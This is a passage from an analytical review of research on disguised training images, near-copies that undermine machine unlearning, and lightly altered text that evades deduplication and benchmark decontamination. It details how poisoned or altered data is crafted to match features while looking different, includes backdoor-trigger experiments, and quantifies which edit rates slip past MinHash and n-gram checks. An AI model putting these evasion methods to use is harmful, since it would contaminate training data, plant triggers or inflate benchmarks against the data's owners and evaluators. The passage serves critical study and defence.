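In both experiments, the disguises made up the whole training set. The test closest to a real dataset mixed disguises with ordinary pictures. Lu and colleagues added a red "A" to five photographs of faces and made a disguise of each one that hid the letter. They put 20 copies of each disguise into a training set with 1,000 other faces. After training, 3 of the 20 faces the model generated had the letter.

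With only 20 outputs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 38%. The test also relied on 20 copies of each disguise. If those copies were identical files, as seems likely, deduplication by exact hashing would have kept one of each, and the disguises would have made up 5 of 1,005 training images (0.5%) instead of 9% of the set. Nobody has tested whether the letter would still have appeared.

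### How different a disguise can look

Disguises that share little with their originals were much harder to make. The bottles were easy because the original and the base were the same photograph apart from one letter. For the sunflowers, Lu and colleagues used a base with a drawing of a house over a blurred version of the painting, which kept the painting's colours in place. When they tried the same drawing on a white background, the tool learned nothing about sunflowers. For style, they also tried a random ImageNet photograph as the base, and the generator picked up some of the style but lost the structure of the original picture.

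The weight α creates a similar trade-off. If appearance counts for too little, the protected material is visible in the disguised image, but if it counts for too much, the image hides the material so well that the generator may not learn it.

These limits suggest that some of the disguises would be easier to catch than their definition implies. A blurred painting keeps its broad areas of light and dark, which PDQ records, and the watercolours keep the layout of the scenes they hide. An owner who had the originals might catch some of these disguises with an ordinary perceptual hash, unless the drawing on top changed the pattern too much. A hash could also match a disguised bottle with the photograph that has the letter on it, but it wouldn't help an owner who had only the letter. Lu and colleagues did not run a perceptual hash on their disguises, so this is a guess.

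In the earlier study, unrelated pictures were much easier to match under CLIP-type encoders. One likely reason is that CLIP summarises a whole picture in one list of numbers, while the autoencoder's latent is a 32 × 32 grid that follows the layout of the image. A disguised image has to match that grid everywhere, including in regions where the base looks nothing like the original. So a picture of fruit could plausibly match a lighthouse's features under CLIP, but Lu and colleagues' results don't establish that this disguise would work well against a latent diffusion model.

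Training programs often flip images at random, which could also interfere with a disguise. Flipping did little harm to the hidden symbol but made the sunflowers harder to learn. But Lu and colleagues got better results with disguises that allowed for flips, so an owner can't rely on flipping as a defence.

They don't establish how many disguises it would take to affect a model trained on a large dataset. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) studies the same question for ordinary pictures. It defines the *imitation threshold* as the smallest number of training images of a concept, such as an artist's style, that a model needs to imitate it. Training many large models with different numbers of images would cost too much, so the researchers estimate the threshold by comparing how often concepts occur in training data with how well a model imitates them. A disguise is no more informative than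 the image it hides, so someone using disguises would probably need at least as many images as the threshold for undisguised ones.

### Finding a disguise by decoding it

Lu and colleagues propose a two-step search for someone who has the protected image. The first step encodes that image and every training image, then picks out the training images whose latents are close to the protected one's. This works like semantic deduplication, except that it uses the generator's own encoder and compares the dataset with an outside collection of protected works. The outside collection is necessary because a disguise is meant to replace its original. If the original isn't in the dataset, ordinary deduplication has nothing to match the disguise with.

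Two latents might be close by chance, so the next step is to run each suspect's latent through the decoder. If E is the encoder, D the decoder, c the protected image and x its disguise, then

D(E(x)) ≈ D(E(c)) ≈ c

The first approximation holds because a successful disguise has nearly the same latent as the original. The second holds because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input. It should therefore reproduce an ordinary photograph of a bottle as the same bottle, but it reproduces a disguised one with the letter "A" on it. In effect, the decoder's output shows what the generator would learn from the image.

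An older experiment with classifiers had a similar result. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Sabour and colleagues altered pictures so that their features inside a network resembled those of a target. Images reconstructed from these features looked like the target.

Decoding can also help without the protected image. If a picture changes a lot when the autoencoder redraws it, it may be a disguise. Lu and colleagues tested this idea on their disguises and 100 ordinary photographs. For each kind of disguise, they set the threshold just low enough to catch every one:

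| What was hidden | Disguises | Ordinary photographs wrongly flagged, without the original | Wrongly flagged by latent search, with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 4 | 42 of 100 | none |
| Content | 3 | 2 of 100 | none |
| Style | 3 | none | none |

The symbol is hard to detect this way because adding one letter changes little of the picture, and the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct ordinary photographs perfectly either. Rombach and colleagues report an average reconstruction quality of 24.2 decibels for an autoencoder of this type, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the range from black to white. The four-pixel example has the same problem, because a decoder that received only the average brightness would redraw the stripes as flat grey whether someone had crafted them or photographed a fence.

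An owner who doesn't know what might be hidden would need the lowest of the three thresholds to catch all ten disguises, and that threshold also flagged 42% of ordinary photographs. Decoding without the original therefore seems impractical as a general filter, though it may be useful for disguises that hide a whole painting.

Latent search did much better, but on an easy test. Lu and colleagues made the disguises using the same distance limit as the search, so every disguise was certain to meet it. The perfect catch rate is therefore weak evidence that the search would catch disguises someone else made with a looser match. The search also made no false matches among 100 photographs, but the true false-match rate could still be up to about 3%, which is far too high for a web-scale dataset. The decoding step could remove many of those errors, but no one has measured how many at that scale.

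Lu and colleagues tried to make disguises that pass the decoding test. The new pictures looked unchanged after passing through the autoencoder, but textual inversion could no longer recover the symbol from them. This is expected, since the decoder can't turn the same latent into both the disguise and the original. They tried this only with symbols, and say that whether such disguises can work needs more study. A disguise that matched its original's features less closely might still teach the generator something while changing less when decoded.

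Both steps also assume that the person searching has the encoder that the disguise targets. This is reasonable for an audit of a particular generator whose autoencoder is public, but the publisher of a dataset may not know which models others will train on it. Some diffusion models work directly on pixels, without a separate encoder. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) found that existing methods for protecting images with small crafted changes all failed against such models. Disguises would probably have the same problem, because there is no compressed version for them to match, but the study did not test them.

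### Should a matching latent count as access?

Lu and colleagues argue that copyright law should take disguises into account in determining whether the accused had access to a work. A claimant also has to show that the output is substantially similar to the work. They cite *Andersen v. Stability AI*. By their account, the court let that case proceed because the artists' images had turned up in a public training dataset. Searching a dataset for an artist's images in this way would miss disguises.

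They propose a broader idea of access, called *acknowledgment*. A training image acknowledges a copyrighted one if their latents are similar, even if the two look different. This makes sense for a deliberate disguise, because the person who made it needed the original to compute the latent, and the generator learned from that latent as if it had trained on the original. A rule based only on visible content would reward people for hiding what they had used. Both sides in a dispute can also measure latent distance.

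Lu and colleagues don't think the idea would change decisions about fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses. They assume that reproducing a protected work is not fair use when the accused had direct access to it. A disguise makes it appear that the work was never used, so the accused can claim that the output is original. Acknowledgment is meant to defeat that claim. The argument depends on the assumption about fair use, which the paper doesn't defend in any detail.

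A greater difficulty is that similar latents don't prove copying. In the four-pixel example, someone who had never seen the flat grey picture could draw the stripes, and the drawing would still "acknowledge" it. Lu and colleagues added the decoding step to their detection method to rule out such chance matches, but their definition of acknowledgment mentions only similarity. Whether an image meets the definition also depends on the encoder and the threshold. The same picture could acknowledge a painting under one company's model but not another's, or stop doing so when a company replaced its autoencoder.

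The definition could also be too broad. The paper's style experiment produced disguises with latents close to those of pictures in Van Gogh's style. Latent distance doesn't distinguish an artist's style from the parts of a picture that copyright protects. This matters less if acknowledgment replaces only the access requirement, because a claimant would still have to show that the output is substantially similar to a protected work.

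It is also unclear who should be responsible. Lu and colleagues warn that a company might collect disguises by accident and infringe without knowing it. Acknowledgment describes the data, not anyone's conduct, so it treats this company the same as someone who planted the disguises. A court might reasonably want to distinguish the two. Latent similarity therefore seems better used as evidence of access, which other evidence could support or rebut, than as the definition of access.

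Another approach is to test the model instead of the training data. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how much a model's output would change depending on whether a particular image was in its training data. The method requires neither the dataset nor the original prompts, so a disguise that fooled someone inspecting the images would not necessarily defeat it. But a positive result would show only that the model behaves as if it had trained on the work. Someone would still have to search the data to find out whether a disguised image was responsible and who had added it.

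## An unlearning experiment in which deduplication caught about half the near-copies

Lu and colleagues tried their latent search on ten disguises that were certain to meet its distance limit. Ye and colleagues presented a harder test of a filter at USENIX Security in August 2025. They made near-copies of hundreds of images, and a filter that compares features caught about half. The researchers wanted to know whether near-copies could make an honest model owner look dishonest, so most of their measurements concern what happens after someone asks the owner to delete data.

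### A deletion request that backfires

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain items had never been in its training data. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) define the aim as getting close to the result of retraining from scratch without those items. Retraining is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed faster approximations, which they still compare with retraining.

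The contributor in this study exploits the originals that remain after a deletion. Suppose a photographer has 600 pictures in a public dataset, a contributor adds a near-copy of each, and a company trains a classifier on everything. Even if the company deletes the near-copies and retrains, the new model may classify them suspiciously well. The company can't easily answer the contributor's accusation that it never deleted them, because its dataset contains nothing that looks like the deleted items.

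### Making the near-copies

For an original o, Ye and colleagues look for a near-copy x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖E(x) − E(o)‖₁ − λ‖x − o‖₁

E is an encoder, and each pair of bars with a subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute differences, taken over features in the first term and over pixels in the second. The formula therefore favors a small feature distance and a large pixel distance, and λ sets the balance between them. In feature collision, the second term keeps the crafted picture close to a chosen base image. Here there is no base image, so the near-copy only has to look different from its original.

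Ye and colleagues trained one autoencoder on all the originals to convert each into a near-copy, instead of solving this separately for each picture. They suggest the intermediate layers of a public image classifier, such as MobileNetV2, as a possible E.

Two pictures can be far apart in pixel distance and still look alike. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Adding 0.1 to every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a total difference of about 307, but a viewer would see the same picture slightly brighter. Turning a black 10 × 10 patch white gives almost the same total, 300, and hides about a tenth of the picture. Ye and colleagues also tried SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and is closer to what a viewer notices, but they report that training had trouble converging with it. Their summed pixel change therefore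 doesn't show how different the near-copies looked.

### The filter and its catch rate

The main experiments used 600 items to be deleted from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Ye and colleagues trained a small network of their own design and a ResNet, a standard deeper network. The filter compared features from a public classifier, such as VGG16.

The owner in these experiments runs the filter when the deletion request arrives, not before training, and can refuse to delete a requested item that matches another in the training set. This is easier than cleaning a whole dataset. Comparing 600 items with CIFAR-10's usual 50,000 training images takes 30 million comparisons, while comparing all pairs of training images would take about 1.25 billion. A false match also does less damage, because someone can review a disputed request before refusing it.

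The filter caught exact copies, so the owner refused those requests and the model didn't change. It caught "approximately 50%" of the near-copies. Ye and colleagues give this figure only for CIFAR-10, and don't report how it changes with the threshold or how often the filter flagged items that weren't copies. Without that false-match rate, the catch rate is hard to interpret, because an owner who refused half of all deletion requests at random would also catch about half the near-copies.

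The experiment also didn't include a perceptual hash, so it is unknown whether a second filter that takes little compute would have caught any of the remaining half. A hash such as PDQ, which ignores increases in brightness and losses of contrast, might have found near-copies that had changed mainly in those ways, but missed those whose layout had changed.

### What the model still knew after retraining

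To measure the consequences, Ye and colleagues considered an owner who removes the originals of any near-copies the filter catches, along with all the requested items, and then retrains. They compared this with a perfect filter that finds every original. The results are for the small network on CIFAR-10:

| What the owner removed | Accuracy on the requested items | Accuracy on unseen test images | Gap in points |
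|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| The near-copies and about half the originals | 75.9% | 68.8% | 7.1 |
| The near-copies and all the originals | 69.5% | 67.7% | 1.8 |

A model that has truly forgotten some items should score about the same on them as on images it has never seen. The last column shows the gap between these two scores. The model nearly meets this standard with a perfect filter, but with the real filter it scores 7.1 points higher on the deleted items. The contributor can present this gap as proof that the items are still in the training set.

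Suppose the half of the near-copies whose originals the owner removed now have 69.5% accuracy, like the items in the last row. The other half must then have about 82.3% accuracy for the average to be 75.9%. That is close to the 84.1% from before any deletion, which suggests that leaving an original in the training set almost cancels the deletion of its near-copy.

If so, keeping all the originals should leave accuracy on the deleted items at about 82%. Ye and colleagues ran that test earlier in the same paper and got 72.2%. This should be higher than the 75.9% they got after removing half the originals, but it is lower. The earlier test seems to come from a separate training run, with slightly different scores before deletion, so differences between runs may be as large as the effect they were trying to measure.

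### How much a gap of seven points can prove

Chance in the choice of items doesn't explain the gap. With 600 items, which the main experiments used, a score of 75.9% has a margin of about 3.4 points either way. But this margin doesn't cover differences between training runs, and Ye and colleagues give no error bars or repeated runs. Their other retraining results allow a rough check. In all of these, the owner deleted the requested items and kept every original:

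| Dataset and network | Items deleted | Accuracy on them before | Accuracy on them after retraining | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 600 | 85.8% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 2,000 | 81.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 600 | 100% | 87.2% | 80.7% |
| SVHN, small network | 600 | 84.8% | 90.3% | 86.5% |
| SVHN, small network | 2,000 | 97.2% | 90.9% | 87.2% |
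| SVHN, ResNet | 600 | 100% | 100% | 94.4% |

The deleted items score above the test images in five of the six rows, which supports the direction of the claim. But with 2,000 items on CIFAR-10, the gap disappears, so a contributor would have no evidence to present. Ye and colleagues still describe the results for 2,000 items as closely mirroring those for 600.

The fourth row is stranger, because accuracy on the deleted items rose by 5.5 points when the owner removed them from the training set. Near-copies can't explain the rise, since the model had trained on both the originals and the near-copies before the deletion. Something else raised the score by almost as much as the gap the contributor would cite as evidence.

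Accuracy is also a weak test of memory, because a classifier can label a picture correctly without having trained on it. If a contributor chose originals that were easy to classify, the model would score high on the near-copies whether or not the owner had deleted anything. A fairer comparison would be to train several models with the originals and several without them, then check whether the accused owner's model resembles the first group. Ye and colleagues' perfect filter is a step towards this, but they report only one result for each way of handling the originals.

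They also ran a test that produced a much larger effect. They added a *trigger* to the contributor's items, a mark that makes a trained model assign any picture carrying it to a chosen class. After retraining, the trigger still worked on 99.96% of the deleted items in both datasets. However, they had also added the trigger to the originals, which stayed in the training set. A real contributor couldn't alter someone else's photographs, so this result has little bearing on the dispute.

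The trigger test has another problem. In one version with exact copies, the trigger worked on 1.14% of the deleted items but 79.3% of the originals after the owner tried a faster unlearning method. A trained network should give the same answer for identical images, so the two sets seem to have differed. Ye and colleagues don't explain why the rates were so far apart.

The data supports a modest version of the claim. Leaving originals in the training set probably raises a model's score on deleted near-copies, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A seven-point gap in one model is not enough to conclude that its owner lied.

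### When the owner doesn't retrain

Better filtering helped only when the owner retrained from scratch. Ye and colleagues also tested *Fisher forgetting*, which adds scaled noise to the model's weights. With this method, accuracy on the deleted items was 83.9% whether the filter caught half the near-copies or all of them, compared with 84.1% before unlearning. The method had barely changed the model, so its failure is better evidence about the method than about near-copies.

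Another method, relabelling, trains the model further on the deleted items with random wrong labels. This lowered accuracy on them to 13.8%, but test accuracy fell to 13.2%, which is close to guessing among ten classes. Extra training on the remaining data brought test accuracy back up to 65.6%, but also brought accuracy on the deleted items back up to 75.6%. A perfect filter gave the same two scores.

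In two further variants, the contributor aims to damage the model rather than embarrass its owner. In *federated learning*, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server. A malicious participant sends near-copies of the shared model and later asks the server to unlearn them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a common fast unlearning method then cut test accuracy from 98.2% to 43.1% even with a filter in place, while retraining kept it at 97.8%. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by collecting rewards in simulated environments, the contributor copies an environment with small changes and asks the owner to unlearn the copy. The program's average reward in the original environment fell from 53.6 to between 47.6 and 48.7, depending on the method. When the owner detected the match and unlearned both environments, the reward fell further, to between 42.1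 and 43.1, because the owner was then unlearning the environment the contributor wanted to damage. Ye and colleagues give no catch rate for either variant.

### Why a feature filter missed feature-matched copies

A filter that compares features should have an advantage in catching items made to match a target's features, and Ye and colleagues call this kind of filter an effective countermeasure to their own method. It still missed about half the near-copies, and there are two main explanations.

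The threshold may have been too strict. In that case, the near-copies were all closer to their originals than unrelated images are to one another, and a looser threshold would have caught the rest at little cost. Alternatively, the two encoders may have disagreed. A near-copy that matches its original under MobileNetV2 may not match under VGG16, just as the striped picture in the four-pixel example matched the flat grey one under only one of the two encoders. These invented feature distances for four near-copies show how both explanations can produce the same catch rate:

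| Explanation | Distances from the originals | Closest unrelated pair | Caught at a threshold of 5 | Threshold needed to catch all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold too strict | 2, 4, 7, 8 | 12 | 2 of 4 | 8, with no false matches |
| Encoders disagree | 2, 4, 15, 20 | 12 | 2 of 4 | 20, with false matches |

Rerunning the filter with the encoder that the near-copies targeted could separate the two explanations. If the filter then caught nearly all of them at the same false-match rate, the disagreement between encoders caused the misses. If it still missed many, either the threshold was too strict or the near-copies weren't close matches. Some may not have been, because one autoencoder had to convert every original and probably did better on some than on others.

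The published results hint that the encoders disagreed. After retraining on CIFAR-10 with all the originals, the small network classified 86.5% of the originals correctly but only 72.2% of the deleted items. If each near-copy had the same features as its original under this network, the two scores should be about equal. The match seems to have carried over only partly to this network, and the same may well be true of VGG16. This evidence is weak because the paper's results for supposedly exact copies contain similar unexplained differences.

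The small images could also have lowered the catch rate. Developers usually train VGG16 on much larger pictures, and a 32 × 32 image has little detail to help it tell two lorries apart. Unrelated images may therefore have similar features, which would force an owner to choose a stricter threshold. The catch rate for full-sized photographs might be higher or lower than the 50% for these images.

An owner who checks a deletion request after training can use a better encoder, the trained model itself. Ye and colleagues count a near-copy as successful only if that model gives it features close to the original's. If the features aren't close, the model is less likely to treat the two images alike, and the contributor has less to complain about. Comparing the trained model's features would therefore test for the similarity that causes the dispute. It might produce more false matches, because a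 classifier tends to place all images of a class near one another. Ye and colleagues didn't test this comparison.

### Whether retraining can fail

Ye and colleagues conclude that retraining, the "gold standard" of unlearning, can fail. This is impossible under Radić and colleagues' definition, which makes retraining without the deleted items the standard for other methods. They disagree about whether an owner who agrees to delete an item promises to remove that item's contribution or everything the model has learned that resembles the item.

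Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting Similar Samples* that unlearning should remove all of an item's influence, including influence it shares with similar items. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, instead treats unlearning as a claim about a precisely specified set of data. A model may still give similar answers after unlearning because it learned them from other data that the owner is allowed to use. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between removing a record's influence and removing the knowledge associated with it.

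The narrower promise seems more workable. Under the broader one, a contributor who had copied a photographer's pictures could require the model's owner to delete the photographer's originals too. Ye and colleagues' countermeasure of removing the originals improves the model's score in the contributor's test, but it gives the contributor control over another person's data.

Under the narrower promise, the owner still has to show that the deletion happened. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show that different datasets can produce the same model, so inspecting the model can't establish which data went into it. They conclude that an owner can only make an auditable claim about the procedure, for example that a particular algorithm ran on a particular dataset.

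*zkUnlearner* (2025) follows this approach with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof could clear an honest company of the contributor's accusation, regardless of the model's accuracy on the deleted items. It wouldn't reveal any near-copies, because a training run that excludes the requested items but keeps the originals still counts as a correct deletion.

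A filter that catches half the near-copies could still help the owner in a dispute. If 300 of the contributor's 600 items match 300 of one photographer's pictures, the owner can show an auditor those pairs, which would be hard to explain as coincidence. Ye and colleagues handle each item separately, so their results don't reflect this combined evidence. It doesn't help an owner who wants to keep near-copies out of the training data, because the other 300 stay in.

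### Follow-up work and accidental cases

Xu and colleagues followed up the unlearning result, but three of the six also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication. They call the original study's accuracy measure coarse and use a more direct one. For images, they reconstruct training pictures from the trained network and compare them with the deleted picture using SSIM. After retraining, the reconstructions still resembled the deleted picture when the training set contained altered versions of it, but not when the set contained no similar pictures.

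This is clearer evidence than a gap in accuracy, but the altered versions are still in the training set and look something like the deleted picture, so a reconstruction of one of them would also look like it. The experiment shows that the model retains information about the pictures left in its training set. Xu and colleagues didn't craft pictures to match features while looking different, and they didn't try to catch the altered versions with a deduplication filter, so their work doesn't test the 50% catch rate.

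Their defence is to delete the retained pictures most similar to the requested one before retraining. On altered versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, removing five similar pictures made the reconstructions clearly different from the target. On Fashion-MNIST, this lowered accuracy by only 0.5% compared with ordinary retraining. But they choose the similar pictures by SSIM, which measures appearance, so the defence would probably miss an original that looks different from its near-copy. Like Ye and colleagues' countermeasure, it also deletes other people's data.

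The same confusion can arise without a malicious contributor. *LoTUS* (2025) reports that in MUFAC, a dataset for testing unlearning methods, some identical images appeared under different filenames in both the set to be forgotten and the set to be kept. An unlearning method tested on it could have seemed to fail because the model was still training on copies of images it was meant to forget. The researchers found these copies with image hashing and removed them. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check unlearning, lists duplicate data from different users as an open problem.

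Common checks are poorly suited to such cases. A *membership inference* test estimates from a model's output whether an item was in its training data. According to *SMS* (2025), it usually gives only a rough result, because training and test sets tend to contain similar items. Ye and colleagues avoided it because a well-trained model's outputs on training and test items are often too similar to tell apart.

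Deduplicating before training doesn't remove the problem either. Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026), in *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, study a filter that keeps the earlier of two similar records and excludes the later one. If someone then deletes the earlier record, retraining by the same rule brings the later one in. So if a contributor's near-copy had arrived before the photographer's picture, deleting the near-copy would add the original to the training set, and the new model could learn from it what the owner had just agreed to delete. To reproduce the training correctly after such a request, the owner must also keep some of the excluded data. Jayraj and colleagues show that the excluded records the owner may still need depend on how many future deletions the service promises to support.

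## Reworded text that token matching misses

Training usually changes every layer of a language model, so the model has no fixed encoder like the one in Lu and colleagues' image generators. For text, "the same features" must therefore refer to the effect of training, much as in Kazdan and colleagues' definition of effective duplicates.

Whether two texts match in this sense also depends on what a tester measures afterwards. A copy of a sentence with "not" inserted reverses the claim, but it could still teach a model the original's wording because almost all of the tokens are the same. A translation could teach the model the original's content despite sharing almost no tokens with it. Most of the careful measurements so far concern wording.

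### Copies with a few tokens replaced

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy helps a model memorize the original. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and chose half at random. For each chosen passage, they inserted the original and nine altered copies at random points in a public-domain book. They then further trained a pretrained model once on the resulting 100 books, or about 8.8 million tokens.

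To test the model's memory, the researchers compared how well it predicted each original passage with how well a second model that had not trained on the books did. An unusually good prediction suggests that the passage was in the training data. They scored all 200 passages this way and calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unplanted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

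They also needed to know what exact copies would have done, so they repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies of each passage. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.61 with one exact copy and 0.96 with ten. They could then look up the number of exact copies, ν, that gave the same AUC as the original plus its nine altered copies. The value of one altered copy, compared with an exact one, is

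ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

The subtraction removes the original, which was always in the data. In one run with ten replaced tokens per copy, the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was (6.36 − 1)/9, or about 0.60. The average over five runs was 0.65, so two such copies add more than one exact copy does.

The table shows these GPT-Neo results next to the probability that MinHash-LSH would compare the altered passage with the original. That probability comes from the earlier formula, with ten hashes per bucket, eleven buckets and five-token sequences. The calculation assumes that the passage is a whole document and that the changes are spread evenly through it.

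| Tokens replaced out of 100 | Value of one altered copy (ρ) | Chance that MinHash-LSH compares the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0 |

Memorization falls gradually as the number of changes to a copy grows, but the chance that the filter compares the copy with the original falls sharply. A copy with five to ten replaced tokens keeps most of its effect on the model and has little or no chance of reaching the filter's final check.

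The other models gave similar results. With ten tokens replaced, ρ ranged from 0.60 for Google's Gemma-2B to 0.65 for GPT-Neo. With half the tokens replaced, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 across the four models. Changing the learning rate or the passage scoring method changed the AUC but hardly affected ρ.

Like replacing tokens, inserting random ones can leave much of the effect in place. When Shilov and colleagues cut each passage into 20-token pieces and put ten random tokens between them, ρ was 0.70. It was 0.48 when they scattered the same pieces separately through the training data, so the model must have linked the pieces across the noise. They suspect that attention, which weights some earlier tokens more than others, learns to skip the random ones, but they didn't test this. Changing the token order weakened the effect more, as reversing the relative order of just 10% of token pairs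 lowered ρ to about 0.53.

These values measure how much altered copies reinforce memorization of an original that is also in the training data. They don't measure how well a model would memorize a passage it had seen only in altered form, which would matter to someone using copies to replace a protected text.

Memorization was also modest in absolute terms. When Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the first half of a passage, it reproduced the second half exactly for only 4 of 100 passages, even after training on ten exact copies of each. The word overlap of its continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.175 after ten exact copies and 0.062 after one. With nine copies that had ten tokens replaced, the average was 0.108, about 40% of the way from the lower figure to the higher. That share is smaller than the 0.65 from the AUC test, although scores varied a lot between passages.

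### Altered copies in real datasets

The same three researchers first studied altered copies as a way to make copyright traps that survive deduplication. A *copyright trap* is a unique passage that writers plant in their own work to test later whether a model trained on it. Earlier traps needed up to 1,000 identical copies to work, and ordinary deduplication would remove most of them. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested traps whose copies differed slightly. With ten copies of each trap and four of 100 tokens replaced in each altered copy, the AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy. A contributor can therefore have an honest reason to plant near-copies that survive deduplication.

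They also looked for altered copies that occur naturally in The Pile, a large public training dataset. They sampled 2,000 sequences of 100 tokens that each occurred between 32 and 1,024 times, and searched for versions with at most four tokens replaced. Almost 30% of the sequences had at least one such version, and for 10% the altered copies outnumbered the exact ones. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only about 80% of The Pile and skipped altered versions that occurred just once.

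The Pile had not been through the strictest kinds of deduplication, so in their 2026 study Shilov and colleagues turned to SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset. Its makers had deduplicated a larger dataset by removing documents whose 13-token sequences had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, which cut the data by almost half. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 sequences that still occurred about 1,000 times each, scanned 5% of SlimPajama for versions within a given number of token edits, and scaled up the counts to the full dataset.

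Besides its 1,000 exact copies, each sequence had, on average, about 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits. Within 50 edits, the total was more than 25,000. Many came from text that follows a template. Wikipedia's articles about French communes, for example, differ in little besides the commune's name and a few facts. Others were software licences with small differences in formatting, or nearly identical excerpts from books.

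Altered copies survived at this scale partly because the filter compared whole documents. Two long pages can share a licence or a paragraph and still have a low Jaccard similarity. The length of the sequences also mattered. When Shilov and colleagues measured their altered passages by 13-token Jaccard similarity, most alterations brought it close to zero, including many that left much of the memorization intact.

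The study estimates that removing repeated passages of 50 tokens, as Lee and colleagues did, would leave about 2,500 altered copies per sequence within 20 edits and about 6,000 within 30. Its other counts put the number within 30 edits before removal at 9,000 or more, so the rule would catch at least a third of them. This rate is rough because the study counted an altered copy as removed only if it shared 50 tokens in a row with the chosen sequence, and a match with other text in the dataset could remove it too.

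To check whether natural variants affect a model as planted ones do, the researchers repeated the memorization test with 50 sequences and their variants from SlimPajama. Each variant within 10 edits of the original counted as 0.71 of an exact copy, compared with 0.67 for those with 21 to 30 edits and 0.32 for those with 41 to 50. At those rates, thousands of altered copies could have more effect than 1,000 exact ones. However, each test used only nine altered copies per passage, and the effect of each additional copy may shrink long before there are thousands.

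The 100 sequences are also far from typical, because Shilov and colleagues chose text that occurred very often. They didn't expect random passages to have many altered copies. More than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times, though many of these may be overlapping stretches of the same licences and templates. The results show that deduplicated datasets still contain a lot of lightly varied boilerplate, but they are weaker evidence of how often a distinctive passage, such as a page from a novel, survives in altered form.

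### What models memorized after deduplication

The survival of altered copies may help explain an older result. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested 1.5-billion-parameter models that Lee and colleagues had trained in 2021 on C4 and on deduplicated versions of it. They prompted each model with text from the original C4 and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Of the sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the model trained on the full dataset completed 3.6%, and the model trained without repeated 50-token passages completed 1.2%.

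Deduplication therefore cut memorization by two-thirds for these sequences. It stopped helping for those that had occurred more than about 100 times, and the models completed sequences with at least 408 occurrences more often than any others. Carlini and colleagues suggested that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates. The later work on altered copies supports this explanation, since a passage repeated word for word hundreds of times usually has many variants too. However, nobody has counted the variants left in those versions of C4.

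Some of the remaining 1.2% may not be memorization. In another part of the 2022 study, GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of a set of frequently repeated sequences from The Pile, although it had trained on a different dataset. Most of the sequences it completed were easy to predict, such as runs of numbers or common phrases. A similarly sized model trained on The Pile completed about 40%. Without a comparable baseline for C4, it's hard to say how much of the 1.2% came from duplicates that the filter missed.

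### Altered test questions

Developers also use token matching for decontamination, to find test questions in their training data. Shilov and colleagues describe several of these checks. In 2020, OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for runs equivalent to about 25 tokens that also appeared in test questions. For PaLM, Google discarded test questions if at least 70% of their eight-token sequences appeared in the training data. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. Meta allowed a few mismatched tokens within a match for Llama 2, and for Llama 3 it chose the overlap threshold at which the model's performance diverged most.

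If someone posts a 100-token question online with about every tenth token changed, the longest unchanged run is nine tokens, so the GPT-3 check would miss it. Only about a fifth of its eight-token sequences are intact, well below PaLM's 70% threshold. The GPT-4 check would probably miss it too, because a 50-character string covers roughly a dozen tokens and would almost always include a change. Yet if GPT-Neo's results carry over, the altered question would contribute about 0.65 times as much as an exact copy to memorization of the original wording.

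Shilov and colleagues estimated the size of this gap using SlimPajama. They removed every altered copy that shared 20 tokens in a row with its original, a stricter rule than the GPT-3 check. Each sequence still had thousands of altered copies at distances of 20 to 50 edits, where ρ was at least 0.2.

This is indirect evidence about tests, because the sequences were common web text, not exam questions. Memorizing a question's wording also doesn't necessarily raise a model's score, since the model could do so without learning the answer. If a question is reworded throughout but keeps its reasoning and answer, a model trained on the new version could learn how to solve the original while hardly memorizing its wording. Reflection's extra checks on programming problems, which use embeddings and a language model's judgement, are for such rewrites.

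### Paraphrases and translations

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text but replaces much of its wording. If models memorized meaning, paraphrases would be among the most effective copies. Shilov and colleagues tested this by having three language models paraphrase each passage and planting nine paraphrases alongside the original:

| How they made the copies | Four-token sequences shared with the original, out of 97 | Value of one copy (ρ) |
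|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
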